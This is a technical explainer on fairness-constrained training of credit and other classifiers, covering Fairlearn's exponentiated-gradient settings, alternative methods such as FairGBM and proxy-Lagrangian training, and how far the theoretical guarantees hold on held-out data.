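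Fairlearn's developers describe the bound inconsistently. In the Taiwanese lending example they call it the maximum difference between the largest and smallest values, but the reference page for `UtilityParity`, the class on which these constraints are built, confirms that the bound applies to each group's difference from the overall rate. A bank that relied on the lending example could record a limit of 1 point while allowing a gap of nearly 2 points between groups.

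The recommended bound in the same example is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. That is 1 percentage point for 10,000 applicants and almost 6 percentage points for 300, so the default is probably too strict for a data set of 300.

### The solver's settings

The other settings control the search for a randomised classifier.

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
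| `eps` | 0.01 | The cap on the sum of the multipliers, Λ = 1/`eps` |
| `max_iter` | 50 | The maximum number of rounds |
| `nu` | Set from the data | How close to equilibrium the run must get before it stops |
| `eta0` | 2.0 | The initial learning rate for the multipliers |
| `run_linprog_step` | True | Whether to look for the best mixture after each round |

`eps` is easy to confuse with the constraint's bound because, before version 0.5.0, it set both the bound and the cap. Fairlearn's reference page for `ExponentiatedGradient` still describes `eps` as the "allowed fairness constraint violation", with only a version note explaining that it now sets just the cap. If a bank writes `eps=0.05` and leaves the constraint at its default, the bound is still 0.01. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) found in *BiMi Sheets* that fairness toolkits scatter such details across reference pages, user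 guides and notebooks, and omit some altogether.

The cap Λ still affects how well the result meets the constraint. If a group's rate exceeds the bound by v, the multiplier player can add Λ × v to the Lagrangian. The error rate cannot be more than 1, so at an equilibrium v cannot be more than about 1/Λ, which is `eps`. With the bound and `eps` both set to 0.01, a group's rate can therefore differ from the overall rate on the training data by about 2 percentage points, 1 allowed by the bound and 1 by the solver. The excess over the bound is often much smaller, because the multipliers needed to close a gap tend to be far below the default cap of 100. The example with two classifiers in the previous section needed multipliers of only 1/15 on each of two constraints.

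The remaining details come from an earlier version of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, where the learning rate starts at `eta0`/Λ, or 0.02. Suppose round 1 produces the original lending rule, which accepts 50% of group A and 70% of group B. The first update then gives group A a net multiplier of about −0.11 and group B about +0.05. For a classifier that uses group membership as an input, the threshold for a loan falls from a 50% chance of repayment to about 37% in group A and rises to about 57% in group B. With `eta0` at 4, the thresholds would move twice as far, to about 23% and 63%. Larger steps can close a gap sooner but may overshoot, and the code lowers the learning rate when progress stalls.

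The linear-programming step can save many rounds. The basic algorithm weights every round equally, so it still had a small gap after 104 rounds in the example with two classifiers. The linear programme instead computes the best weights for all the classifiers found so far. It can find the exact mixture, one-fifth h₁ and four-fifths h₂, as soon as the run has produced both classifiers.

If the bank does not set the tolerance `nu`, the code makes it proportional to the standard error of the first classifier's error rate. For 300 applicants and 70 errors, that standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so there is little reason to search for a mixture better by a tenth of a point. With more data, the tolerance shrinks and the run may take longer.

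A search limited to 50 rounds can take more than 50 training runs, because checking for an equilibrium can take extra runs. But easy problems need far fewer rounds than the limit. In *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, a notebook for another toolkit that uses Fairlearn's code, the whole search took 29 training runs.

### What comes back

The fitted model contains a list of classifiers, `predictors_`, and a list of probabilities, `weights_`. Each time the bank calls `predict`, Fairlearn makes a new, separate draw from this mixture for each applicant.

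Choosing a classifier at random can let applicants improve their chances by reapplying. Suppose the weights are 0.2 on h₁ and 0.8 on h₂, and only h₁ would accept a certain person. That person has a 20% chance of a loan. If the bank makes a new draw for each application, applying ten times gives them an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. US credit law also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and a random draw is unlikely to qualify as one.

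The bank can pass Fairlearn a fixed `random_state` to make a call reproducible. But if it handles applicants one at a time and passes the same `random_state` in every call, Fairlearn compares every applicant's probability of acceptance with the same random number between 0 and 1. If that number falls between 0.2 and 0.8, every applicant gets h₂'s prediction, and the groups' selection rates differ by 5 points instead of zero. It is safer to draw one number per person, store it and reuse it if they reapply.

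In their lending example, Fairlearn's developers suggest another way to avoid the problem: deploying just one of the classifiers. They ran the reduction for equalised odds with bounds of 0.01 and 0.02, which produced 17 and 19 classifiers. They discarded any that another classifier beat on both error and fairness, then picked the fairest remaining one whose error was close to the original model's.

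However, the constraint applies to the mixture, not to each classifier in it. The developers picked a classifier from the run with a bound of 0.01, yet its error rates on the test data differed by more than that. Among applicants who would have paid, it refused 22.7% of the women and 14.5% of the men. Among those who would have defaulted, it accepted 24.8% of the women and 16.1% of the men. The developers used the same test data to pick the classifier and to report these figures, so its gaps on new applicants could well be larger.

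### Choosing between Fairlearn's methods

Fairlearn also offers `GridSearch`, the second reduction from the previous section, and `ThresholdOptimizer`, a post-processing method based on the work of Hardt and colleagues.

| | ExponentiatedGradient | GridSearch | ThresholdOptimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Several classifiers with weights | One classifier | Thresholds for each group on one model's scores |
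| Random decisions | Usually | No, if the base learner is deterministic | Usually |
| Protected attribute in training | Required | Required | Required |
| Protected attribute at decision time | Only if it is one of the features | Only if it is one of the features | Required |
| Tolerance limits | Distance from the overall rate | Distance from the overall rate | Range across all groups |

`GridSearch` is the natural choice for a bank that has two groups and needs to give the same applicant the same answer every time. Its default grid has ten multipliers between −2 and 2, which are more than 0.4 apart if evenly spaced. That spacing is coarse, since changing the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.3 was enough to flip the labels of group A's defaulters in the previous section's example. The bank should therefore supply its own finer grid.

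`ThresholdOptimizer` requires the least computation of the methods, since it needs only one trained model. It retrains the bank's existing model unless the bank sets `prefit=True`. To match the groups' rates exactly, it usually has to randomise between two nearby thresholds in a group. Fairlearn's user guide shows this for a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital. Women with scores above 0.110 always get a positive prediction, and women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with 37% probability.

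Since version 0.13.0, Fairlearn has let users relax the match with the `tol` setting, which limits the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. A `tol` of 0.02 is therefore stricter than a `difference_bound` of 0.02. The setting is not available for equalised odds. On the Taiwanese data, `ThresholdOptimizer` left gaps of 0.3 and 3.6 points between men and women in the two error rates, compared with 8 to 9 points for the single classifier taken from the reduction.

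A bank that doesn't know each applicant's group at decision time, or isn't allowed to use it, has to choose one of the reductions and leave the protected attribute out of `X`. Passing the attribute as `sensitive_features` does not make it an input to the classifiers.

The law may settle the choice. Fairlearn's developers warn that separate thresholds for each group might count as disparate treatment in the US or direct discrimination in the EU. The revised US credit rules, effective from 21 July 2026, also restrict special purpose credit programmes that target customers by race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. However, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the regulator's interpretation. The EU AI Act, as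 adopted in 2024, treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It allows developers to process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this exemption does not authorise a different threshold for each race.

IBM's fairness toolkit, AIF360, includes `ExponentiatedGradientReduction`, a wrapper around Fairlearn's algorithm. The wrapper has the same solver defaults as Fairlearn, but it removes the protected attribute from the features before training unless the user changes that setting. It has a public `predict_proba` method, which returns each applicant's probability of acceptance. The bank can name the constraint in a string such as "DemographicParity", but to choose its own bound it should pass a Fairlearn constraint object. AIF360's last release was in April 2024, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, so the bank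 should test the wrapper with its version of Fairlearn before relying on it.

### Signs of trouble

A run can stop before it meets the constraint. In the earlier source code, a run that reaches `max_iter` ends without a warning and returns the best mixture it has found. The bank can check whether `best_gap_`, the most that either player could still gain, is below `nu`. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance, so allowing more rounds or changing `eta0` may help.

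The bank should also measure the gap itself, using the probabilities of acceptance rather than a single set of random decisions. In the example with two classifiers, h₁ and h₂ disagree about at least 15 of the 100 people in group A, so the group's selection rate has a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points across calls, which is more than the default bound.

**The classifier can give everyone the same decision.** A model that accepts everyone or refuses everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds perfectly. Accuracy may not reveal the problem. In the Taiwanese data, 78% of customers did not default, so a model that accepts them all is 78% accurate. The overall selection rate is a better check.

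A partial collapse is harder to spot. When the reduction's new labels are all the same, Fairlearn skips the base learner, uses a constant classifier, and counts the case in `n_oracle_calls_dummy_returned_`. These cases are harmless unless the constant classifier has weight in the final mixture. If a classifier that refuses everyone has a weight of 0.3, the bank turns down three in ten applicants at random, regardless of their records.

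**A group is tiny.** If a group has 20 members in the training data, each decision changes its selection rate by 5 points, so a single classifier will rarely get within 1 point of the overall rate. The reduction can do so by mixing classifiers, but the match may not hold for new applicants. Small groups also get very large weights. Suppose those 20 people are 2% of the applicants and the net multipliers are −0.1 for their group and +0.1 for everyone else. The reduction then labels all 20 "accept", with a weight of 4 for defaulters and 6 for repayers, while people in the large group have weights close to 1. The rule for applicants like them therefore depends heavily on which 20 people happened to apply. The bank could loosen the bound, collect more data or, where it makes sense, merge groups.

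**Equality can come from making one group worse off.** None of these constraints specifies which group's rate should move, so the bank should compare each group's selection and error rates before and after. Under equalised odds, `ThresholdOptimizer` can match error rates by making some groups' predictions worse, as in the background section's example. In the hospital example, with race as the protected attribute, the model predicted best for Asian patients. To match the other groups' error rates, the method ignored an Asian patient's score 44.5% of the time and instead made a positive prediction with a probability of 51.1%. It ignored white patients' scores only 7% of the time.

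Some fairness constraints can be met by making predictions worse for one group without improving them for another, which Fairlearn's developers call "leveling down". A bank that wants to rule this out can use `BoundedGroupLoss`, which sets a ceiling on each group's error. Making predictions worse for one group does not bring another group's error below that ceiling.

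## Other ways to train under a fairness constraint

The reduction can take dozens of training runs and usually returns a mixture of classifiers. A single run that adjusts for fairness during training would take less compute, especially for a large neural network. But most modern training relies on gradients, and selection rates and error rates don't provide useful ones because they change in jumps as the model's parameters change.

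Suppose the bank scores each applicant with a weighted sum of features and lends to everyone who scores above zero. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A small change in the weights usually moves none of the 100 people in group A across zero, so the group's selection rate stays at 50%. A slightly larger change moves one person above zero, and the rate jumps to 51%. The selection rate is therefore a step function of the weights, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) points out that a gradient method can't be expected to work on such a function. The alternatives to the reduction replace it with a smoother one, and some also check the result against the real selection rates during training.

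### Covariance and other smooth substitutes

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit the covariance between group membership and the signed distance d(X) from the classifier's decision boundary. The distance is positive for people the classifier accepts and negative for people it refuses. If zᵢ is 1 for applicants in group A and 0 for those in group B, and z̄ is the average of zᵢ, the constraint is

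−c ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(Xᵢ) ≤ c

For a linear model, the covariance changes smoothly with the weights, and the training problem stays convex, so a standard solver finds the best solution in one run. The bank needs the protected attribute only during training.

With two groups, the covariance equals p_A × p_B × (mean distance in A − mean distance in B), where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the applicants. A covariance of zero therefore means that the average distances match, and the selection rates can still be far apart. Here is a case with ten applicants in each group:

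| | Distances from the boundary | Mean distance | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 people at −1, 2 people at +4 | 0 | 20% |
| Group B | 8 people at +1, 2 people at −4 | 0 | 80% |

The covariance is exactly zero because two very strong applicants in group A offset eight narrow refusals, but the rule fails demographic parity by 60 percentage points.

The substitute can also reject a rule that meets the real constraint. Zafar and colleagues write that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough sample, but this does not hold in general. Suppose the bank accepts half of each group. Accepted applicants are at +1 in group A and +3 in group B, and all rejected applicants are at −1. The mean distance is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, so the covariance is −0.25, and a limit of c = 0 would rule out this classifier even though its selection rates are equal.

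Real data usually cause fewer problems. Zafar and colleagues trained logistic regressions and support vector machines on census incomes and on a bank's marketing records. In both data sets, lower covariance went with more equal selection rates. They acknowledge that they observed this relationship but could not derive it, so a bank using the method has to measure the selection rates after training and tighten c until the gap between them is acceptable.

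On the marketing data, the classifiers equalised the selection rates only by refusing people in the favoured group whom the unconstrained model had accepted. Zafar and colleagues therefore offer a reversed version, which minimises the covariance while keeping the training loss to at most 1 + γ times the unconstrained model's loss. The limit can also apply to each person separately, so that nobody in the favoured group whom the unconstrained model accepted is refused. That variant raised the selection rates of both groups but was less accurate at the same level of equality. For a lender, it would mean more loans to people whom the unconstrained model had classified as bad risks.

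Donini and co-authors (2018) took a similar approach to equal opportunity. They minimise the training loss while limiting the difference between the groups' average losses among people who succeed, and they use a linear loss in the constraint to keep the problem convex. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, describe the result as an orthogonality constraint for kernel methods, which learn curved boundaries by comparing examples with one another. For a linear model with weights w, it is

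|w · (m_A − m_B)| ≤ ε

where m_A and m_B are the average features of past repayers in each group. At ε = 0, the average repayer in group A must get the same score as the average repayer in group B.

This can distort a small model. Suppose repayers in group A average 30,000 in income and 4 years of credit history, and those in group B average 40,000 and 6 years. If the model uses only these two features and adds a point for each thousand of income, it must subtract 5 points for each year of history to give both groups of repayers the same average score. Both then average 10 points, but a longer credit history lowers an applicant's score. More features allow more ways to satisfy the constraint, but it still equalizes only average scores, so the selection rates of repayers can differ between the groups for the same reason as in the table.

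*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) extends this kind of constrained risk minimisation to continuous outcomes and continuous protected attributes, such as age, by dividing them into ranges.

### A substitute for the model, the real constraint for the multipliers

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan noticed that the two players in the Lagrangian game need different information. The model player needs a gradient. The multiplier player only needs to know how large each gap is, which the bank can find by counting decisions. Their proxy-Lagrangian method therefore gives the two players different functions:

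Model player minimises: λ₀ × loss(θ) + Σₖ λₖ × g̃ₖ(θ)

Multiplier player maximises: Σₖ λₖ × gₖ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, gₖ is the real violation of constraint k, and g̃ₖ is a smooth substitute that is never smaller than gₖ. The multipliers, including the weight λ₀ on the loss, sum to 1.

Von Neumann's theorem no longer applies, because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. An equilibrium of the earlier kind may still exist, but computer scientists know of no efficient way to find one in such games.

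Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium is enough. Over the whole run, the model player must do nearly as well as it would have done with any one fixed model. The multiplier player must meet a stricter condition, that no systematic swap, such as moving all its weight on the loss to constraint 2 in every round, would have improved its result by much.

The swap test keeps violations of the real constraint small. The final classifier is a mixture that draws the model from each round with a probability proportional to λ₀, the weight on the loss in that round. The multiplier player gains nothing from this weight. If the mixture violated constraint 2 by a wide margin, the player would have gained a lot by moving the weight to constraint 2 in every round. The test rules out such a gain, so the violation must be small.

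The guarantee for accuracy is weaker because it is relative to the best model that satisfies the substitute constraints, which are stricter than the real ones. It also requires either a convex problem or a solver that can find near-optimal models. For neural networks, Cotter and colleagues use ordinary stochastic gradient descent and give no guarantee.

A run can produce hundreds of models, too many to deploy. As in Fairlearn, a linear programme finds the best mixture of these models, and Cotter and colleagues prove that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints.

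They tested the method on census data by predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Four constraints required the true positive rates for women, men, Black people and white people each to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives results on test data, with the true positive rates of the two disadvantaged groups shown as percentages of the overall rate.

| Training method | Error | Women | Black people |
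|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Substitute for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Substitute for the model player only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used the substitute, a hinge function, the method overshot the target and lost accuracy. A hinge function overcounts clear refusals. In the lending example, it would count an applicant with a score of −3 as four refusals. When the multipliers were based on the real constraint, the rates reached 95.0% on the training data and narrowly missed the target on the test data, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Both constrained classifiers were mixtures of three models.

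### Gradient boosting

For tabular data, banks often use gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. A reduction trains a complete boosted model in every round. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, instead update the multipliers between one tree and the next:

1. For each applicant, calculate how a small change in score would affect the loss plus the weighted substitute constraints.
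2. Fit a small tree that moves the scores in the direction that lowers this total, and add it to the model.
3. Count each group's real errors and raise the multipliers on the gaps.

For equal opportunity, the substitute for counting refused repayers is to add log(1 + e^(−s)) for each repayer, where s is the repayer's score. A repayer accepted with a score of 2 adds 0.13, and one refused with a score of −2 adds 2.13.

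Satisfying FairGBM's substitute constraint doesn't guarantee that the real one is satisfied. FairGBM subtracts one group's average from another's, and the difference between two overestimates can be smaller than the real gap. The multipliers depend on the real gap and can often correct for this, but they can influence the model only through the substitute.

FairGBM's theoretical guarantee applies to a randomised classifier that picks a random number t for each applicant and uses only the first t trees. This takes no extra memory, because the full model already contains every shorter one. A bank can instead use all the trees every time, which gives consistent decisions but no guarantee.

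Cruz and colleagues, who worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, compared FairGBM with Fairlearn on census data covering 1.6 million people. They used equal opportunity between men and women as the constraint. A fairness score of 100% means equal rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness score | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 81.1% | 74.6% | 4.6 hours |
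| FairGBM | 81.7% | 99.3% | 9.9 hours |
| Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient | 81.6% | 93.8% | 99.4 hours |

The times cover all the settings that Cruz and colleagues tried, 10 for exponentiated gradient and 100 for FairGBM. They limited each exponentiated-gradient run to 10 rounds, while Fairlearn's default limit is 50. With more rounds, exponentiated gradient might have come closer to FairGBM in fairness, but it would have taken even longer.

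In their second test, Cruz and colleagues used 500,000 online applications for a bank account with a credit line, of which 1% were fraudulent. The bank could wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate customers, and the constraint required equal false positive rates across age groups. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud with a fairness score of 87.5%. Boosted trees without the constraint caught 61.1% and scored 66.6%. Fairlearn's grid search scored 98.4% for fairness but caught only 23.7% of the fraud. They left out Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method because it returns yes-or-no decisions based on a 50% threshold, which the bank cannot move afterwards to meet its 5% limit. A lender with few defaults and a fixed loan budget would have the same problem.

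### Neural networks

The simplest way to make a neural network fairer is to add a penalty to its loss, such as 0.4 times the gap between groups. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints because a limit of 2 percentage points means the same thing whatever other limits the bank sets, while the right penalty weight depends on the data and the other penalties.

Constraints are harder to enforce on neural networks because the networks learn from small random batches. If group A makes up 2% of applicants, a batch of 100 contains two of its members on average, and about 13% of batches contain none. The bank can draw the same number of people from each group when it measures the constraint, but its estimates will still be noisy.

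Two recent PyTorch libraries provide constrained training. Cooper, released in 2025, is based on the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the usual multipliers:

loss + Σₖ λₖ × vₖ + (ρ/2) × Σₖ vₖ²

The squared term penalizes large violations heavily even while the multipliers are small. *humancompatible.train* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with several newer algorithms. One of them, SSL-ALM, also pulls the parameters towards a running average of their recent values. Another, the switching subgradient method, estimates the violation at each step, then reduces the loss if the violation is within a tolerance and reduces the violation otherwise.

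Kliachkin and colleagues tested these two algorithms on an income-prediction task with 46,144 people in Virginia. They required the positive rate in each of five marital-status groups to be within 5 percentage points of the overall rate. Both algorithms stayed within this limit in one-minute runs on a laptop, and SSL-ALM reduced the loss faster. The rates came from a library of differentiable fairness measures, so a bank using this method would still have to count the model's actual decisions to check the limit.

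A larger comparison shows why the choice of constraint matters. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The table shows test results for the unconstrained network, a penalised one and the four constrained algorithms. The gaps in selection rates are twice the benchmark's own measure, which is half the gap when there are two groups.

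| Training method | Error | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.9% | 19.6 points |
| Penalty | 21.1% | 18.2 points |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 16.6 points |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 11.6 points |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 17.2 points |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 20.6 points |

The switching subgradient method satisfied the loss constraint best on the training data, but the network it trained had a gap in selection rates no smaller than the unconstrained network's. A network can be equally accurate for two groups and still select them at very different rates. A bank that wants demographic parity has to constrain selection rates, or a close substitute for them.

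In a second experiment, with five marital-status groups, a well-chosen penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms. Choosing the penalty took preliminary runs, and the results were sensitive to its weight. Kliachkin and colleagues found SSL-ALM less sensitive to its settings. They know of no algorithm guaranteed to converge when the loss and the constraints are both non-convex, have kinks, and are estimated from random batches.

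### Extending the reduction to scores, subgroups and several decisions

The regression version of the reduction pairs each applicant with every threshold on a grid, which quickly enlarges the training data. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues used 40 thresholds, so 1,000 applicants became 40,000 training examples. According to their theory, the number of thresholds should typically grow in proportion to the square root of the number of applicants, so 10,000 applicants with 100 thresholds would give a million examples.

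They also offer a shortcut that keeps the data at their original size. For each applicant, the bank calculates which score would have the lowest loss at the current multipliers, then fits an ordinary regression to those target scores. This heuristic did about as well as the full method in most of their experiments and ran much faster. On least-squares tasks, the reduction matched or beat an earlier method that only removes the correlation between scores and the protected attribute. It did slightly worse than the original classification reduction on census incomes, although that method equalises selection rates at only one threshold.

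A ceiling on each group's error can be impossible to meet. The regression algorithm checks for this and reports failure. Agarwal and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign that the bank needs more data or better features for the affected group.

**Overlapping subgroups.** A rule can treat groups equally on each attribute separately but very unequally on combinations of attributes. Suppose groups A and B each contain 50 men and 50 women, and the bank accepts every woman in group A, every man in group B and nobody else. The selection rate is 50% for group A, group B, men and women, but zero for men in group A and women in group B. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) call this fairness gerrymandering.

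Writing a separate constraint for each combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 subgroups if each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, and the benchmark of Kliachkin and colleagues allows for up to 5.7 billion subgroups. Kearns and co-authors replace the list of multipliers with a second learning algorithm, an auditor, which searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. The main learner then trains with penalties for the violations found so far, and the auditor searches again.

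The auditor's search is a hard learning problem in the worst case, so a practical auditor may miss a badly treated subgroup. The constraint also allows larger gaps for smaller subgroups, because it multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. A gap of 50 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants counts as a violation of only 1 point.

**More than two decisions.** In each round, the generalised exponentiated gradient method of March 2026 calculates a weight for every possible decision about an applicant, makes the decision with the highest weight the new label, and trains on that label. This loses nothing when there are two possible decisions, but with three it can lose the difference between the two that weren't chosen. For example, if the weights are 0.8 for a full loan, 0.6 for a smaller loan and −1 for a refusal, the smaller loan is nearly as good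 as the full one, but training penalises it as heavily as a refusal.

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the algorithm with logistic regression on seven data sets with three or more possible outcomes, and measured fairness in three ways. In 19 of the 21 resulting comparisons, at least one version of the algorithm was better than the unconstrained model on both fairness and predictive quality. Predictive quality fell on the two data sets with the most possible outcomes, which recorded crime rates and obesity levels.

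The experiments also included three data sets with only two outcomes, one of them German credit records. Enforcing demographic parity alone increased the differences in error rates on census incomes. Enforcing demographic parity and equalised odds together reduced all three unfairness measures on all three data sets, though usually by less than a constraint designed for one measure did. On the data sets with several outcomes, the algorithm did best with boosted trees as the base learner, but with random forests, an older method that resamples the training data gave better results.

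### Choosing a method

The data sizes below combine the published tests with the cost of each method.

| Method | Suitable learner | Constraint | Data size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Any classifier that accepts weights | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds | Any size at which dozens of training runs are affordable |
| Covariance constraint | Logistic regression, support vector machines | Demographic parity, approximately | Tens of thousands of rows |
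| Orthogonality constraint | Linear and kernel models | Equal opportunity, approximately | Small or medium, since kernel methods slow down as data grow |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | Linear models and neural networks | Any limit on selection rates or error rates | Large, since it trains on batches |
| FairGBM | Gradient-boosted trees | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates | Tested on 500,000 to 1.6 million rows |
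| SSL-ALM | Neural networks | Differentiable versions of group rates or losses | Trains on batches; tested on fewer than 50,000 rows |
| Fair regression | Models that return a score | Demographic parity at every threshold, or a ceiling on each group's error | About 1,000 rows for the full method, tens of thousands with the shortcut |
| Subgroup auditing | Any classifier that accepts weights | Demographic parity or equal false positive rates across many subgroups | Large enough to measure the smallest subgroup of interest |
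| Generalised exponentiated gradient | Classifiers that accept weights and several labels | Demographic parity, equalised odds, or both | Tested on 1,000 to 31,000 rows |

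## What the guarantees cover, and results on held-out data

The reduction returns a randomised classifier that roughly meets its fairness constraint on past applicants. Agarwal and colleagues prove limits on how far this classifier can be from the best one, and on how much larger the gaps between groups can be among new applicants from the same population. These limits are very loose, so a bank learns more by measuring the gaps on applicants it held out of training.

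### How many rounds the theory allows

The algorithm stops when neither player could gain much by changing its choice. Let νₜ be the most that either player could still gain after t rounds, which this section calls the equilibrium gap. The first theorem limits it:

νₜ ≤ Λ × log(|K| + 1) / (η × t) + η × ρ² × Λ

Here Λ is the cap on the sum of the multipliers, |K| is the number of inequalities, η is the learning rate, and ρ is the largest amount by which any single classifier breaks an inequality. The first term shrinks with each round, while the second depends on the learning rate and stays the same. The bank therefore needs a small learning rate to reach a small gap, but this makes the first term shrink more slowly. With the best learning rate for a given number of rounds, halving the limit takes four times as many rounds.

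In the earlier example with two classifiers, Λ and η were both 1, there were four inequalities, and the worst violation was 13.3 percentage points. After 104 rounds, the theorem limits the equilibrium gap to 0.033, or 10 errors among the 300 applicants. The actual gap is about 0.002, or about half an error.

At Fairlearn's default cap of Λ = 100, the theorem's guarantee is too weak to be useful. For demographic parity with two groups, Agarwal and colleagues show that the algorithm needs at most 16Λ² × log(5)/ν² rounds to reach a gap of ν. For ν = 0.01, that is about 2.6 billion rounds, which would take 82 years at one second per training run. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default. At that point, even with the best learning rate, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is below 72, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

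Agarwal and colleagues' other results hold for any mixture with an equilibrium gap of ν, however few rounds it took to find, so in practice a run's guarantees depend on its measured gap. On the training data, the mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best mixture that satisfies the constraint, and it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/Λ. If Fairlearn reports a `best_gap_` of 0.004, the training error rate is at most 0.8 percentage points above that of the best mixture that satisfies the constraint.

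Fairlearn's reference page gives a looser guarantee, that the violation is at most 2 × (`eps` + `best_gap_`). With both at 0.01, the limit is 4 percentage points, twice the theorem's bound.

A bank can often tighten the theorem's bound on the excess, (1 + 2ν)/Λ, with a short calculation. The 1 is the largest possible difference between two error rates. Lending to everyone satisfies demographic parity, and in the running example it makes 100 errors on 300 applicants (33.3%). If the mixture makes 74 errors (24.7%), the bank can replace the 1 with the difference, 0.087. With a cap Λ of 100, the bound then falls from about 1 percentage point to about 0.1.

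### From past applicants to new ones

The next theorem is about the population. Let Q* be the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraint among all the people who might apply, and let Q̂ be the mixture the algorithm returns. With high probability,

error of Q̂ ≤ error of Q* + 2ν + sampling error

violation of constraint k by Q̂ ≤ cₖ + (1 + 2ν)/Λ + sampling error in the groups that k compares

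The bank can reduce the terms with ν and Λ by running the algorithm for longer, but it needs more data to reduce the sampling error. For most families of classifiers, the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. The bank estimates the error rate from all the applicants, but it estimates each constraint using only the applicants in the relevant groups. A bank with 100,000 past applicants, 400 of them in group A, may therefore know its error rate precisely but know little about group A's selection rate.

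Solving the training problem much more exactly than the data allow has no benefit, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest raising Λ in proportion to the square root of the number of applicants and lowering ν in inverse proportion to it. The values above, Λ = 100 and ν = 0.01, fit this pattern for 10,000 applicants. The worst-case number of rounds then grows with the square of the number of applicants.

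An appendix to their paper gives the sampling error explicitly. For a group of m people, it is

2R + 2/√m + √(log(2/δ)/(2m))

where δ is the chance that the estimate for this group fails. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in the family can match labels assigned by coin flips. A family that can match random labels can also match accidents in the training data, so its results on those data say less about new people.

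For a group of 400 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 17 percentage points even if R is zero. The theorem doubles this because the bank loosens the constraint by 17 points, so that an unlucky sample does not rule out the best fair classifier, and the sample may understate the true violation by another 17. To get the total down to 1 point, group A would need about 450,000 members. Even then, the guarantee would have only an 80% probability of holding, because the bounds on the three selection rates and the error rate each have a 5% chance of failing.

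### Testing a rule on a small group

A test on held-out applicants gives much tighter estimates. The bank fixes the rule first and then applies it to people who played no part in training, so the complexity of the classifier no longer matters. What remains is ordinary sampling error. If the rule accepts 30% of 400 people in group A, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 2.3 percentage points

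The standard error of group A's selection rate is more than twice a tolerance of 1 point. If the test also includes 1,600 people in group B, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2.6 points. A rule with exactly equal selection rates in the population would show a gap of more than 1 point in about 70% of tests, and a rule with a true gap of 3 points would pass about one test in six. Reducing the standard error of group A's rate to 1 point requires 2,100 people from that group.

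Equalised odds needs even more data, because it divides each group by outcome. If 40 of the 400 people in group A would default, the standard error of a 30% acceptance rate among those 40 is 7.2 percentage points.

Very small groups can reverse the result of a test. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's `ThresholdOptimizer` to eight prediction problems. One used COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants were arrested again. With logistic regression, demographic parity post-processing seemed to widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates among six racial groups from 54.5 to 71.4 percentage points. But the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, whose group could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. When Narla left out these eight people, post-processing narrowed the gap among the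 other 1,227 from 38.5 to 18.7 points.

Narla also found a case where a model overfitted its training data. A random forest predicted maths students' results, and the post-processing chose separate thresholds for boys and girls using the same students the forest had trained on. The forest was 100% accurate on those students, so its scores for them were very different from its scores for new students. The gap between boys and girls on test data rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on students held out from the forest's training, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

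A bank should therefore split its data three ways, using one part to train the model, another to choose thresholds or settings, and the last to measure the gaps. This leaves even fewer members of a small group in each part.

### What the theorems assume

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the base learner always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which ordinary learners do not guarantee. If the learner's penalised error can be up to 0.02 above the lowest possible, the true equilibrium gap could be 0.02 larger than `best_gap_`, and the error rate could be 4 percentage points further from the best possible.

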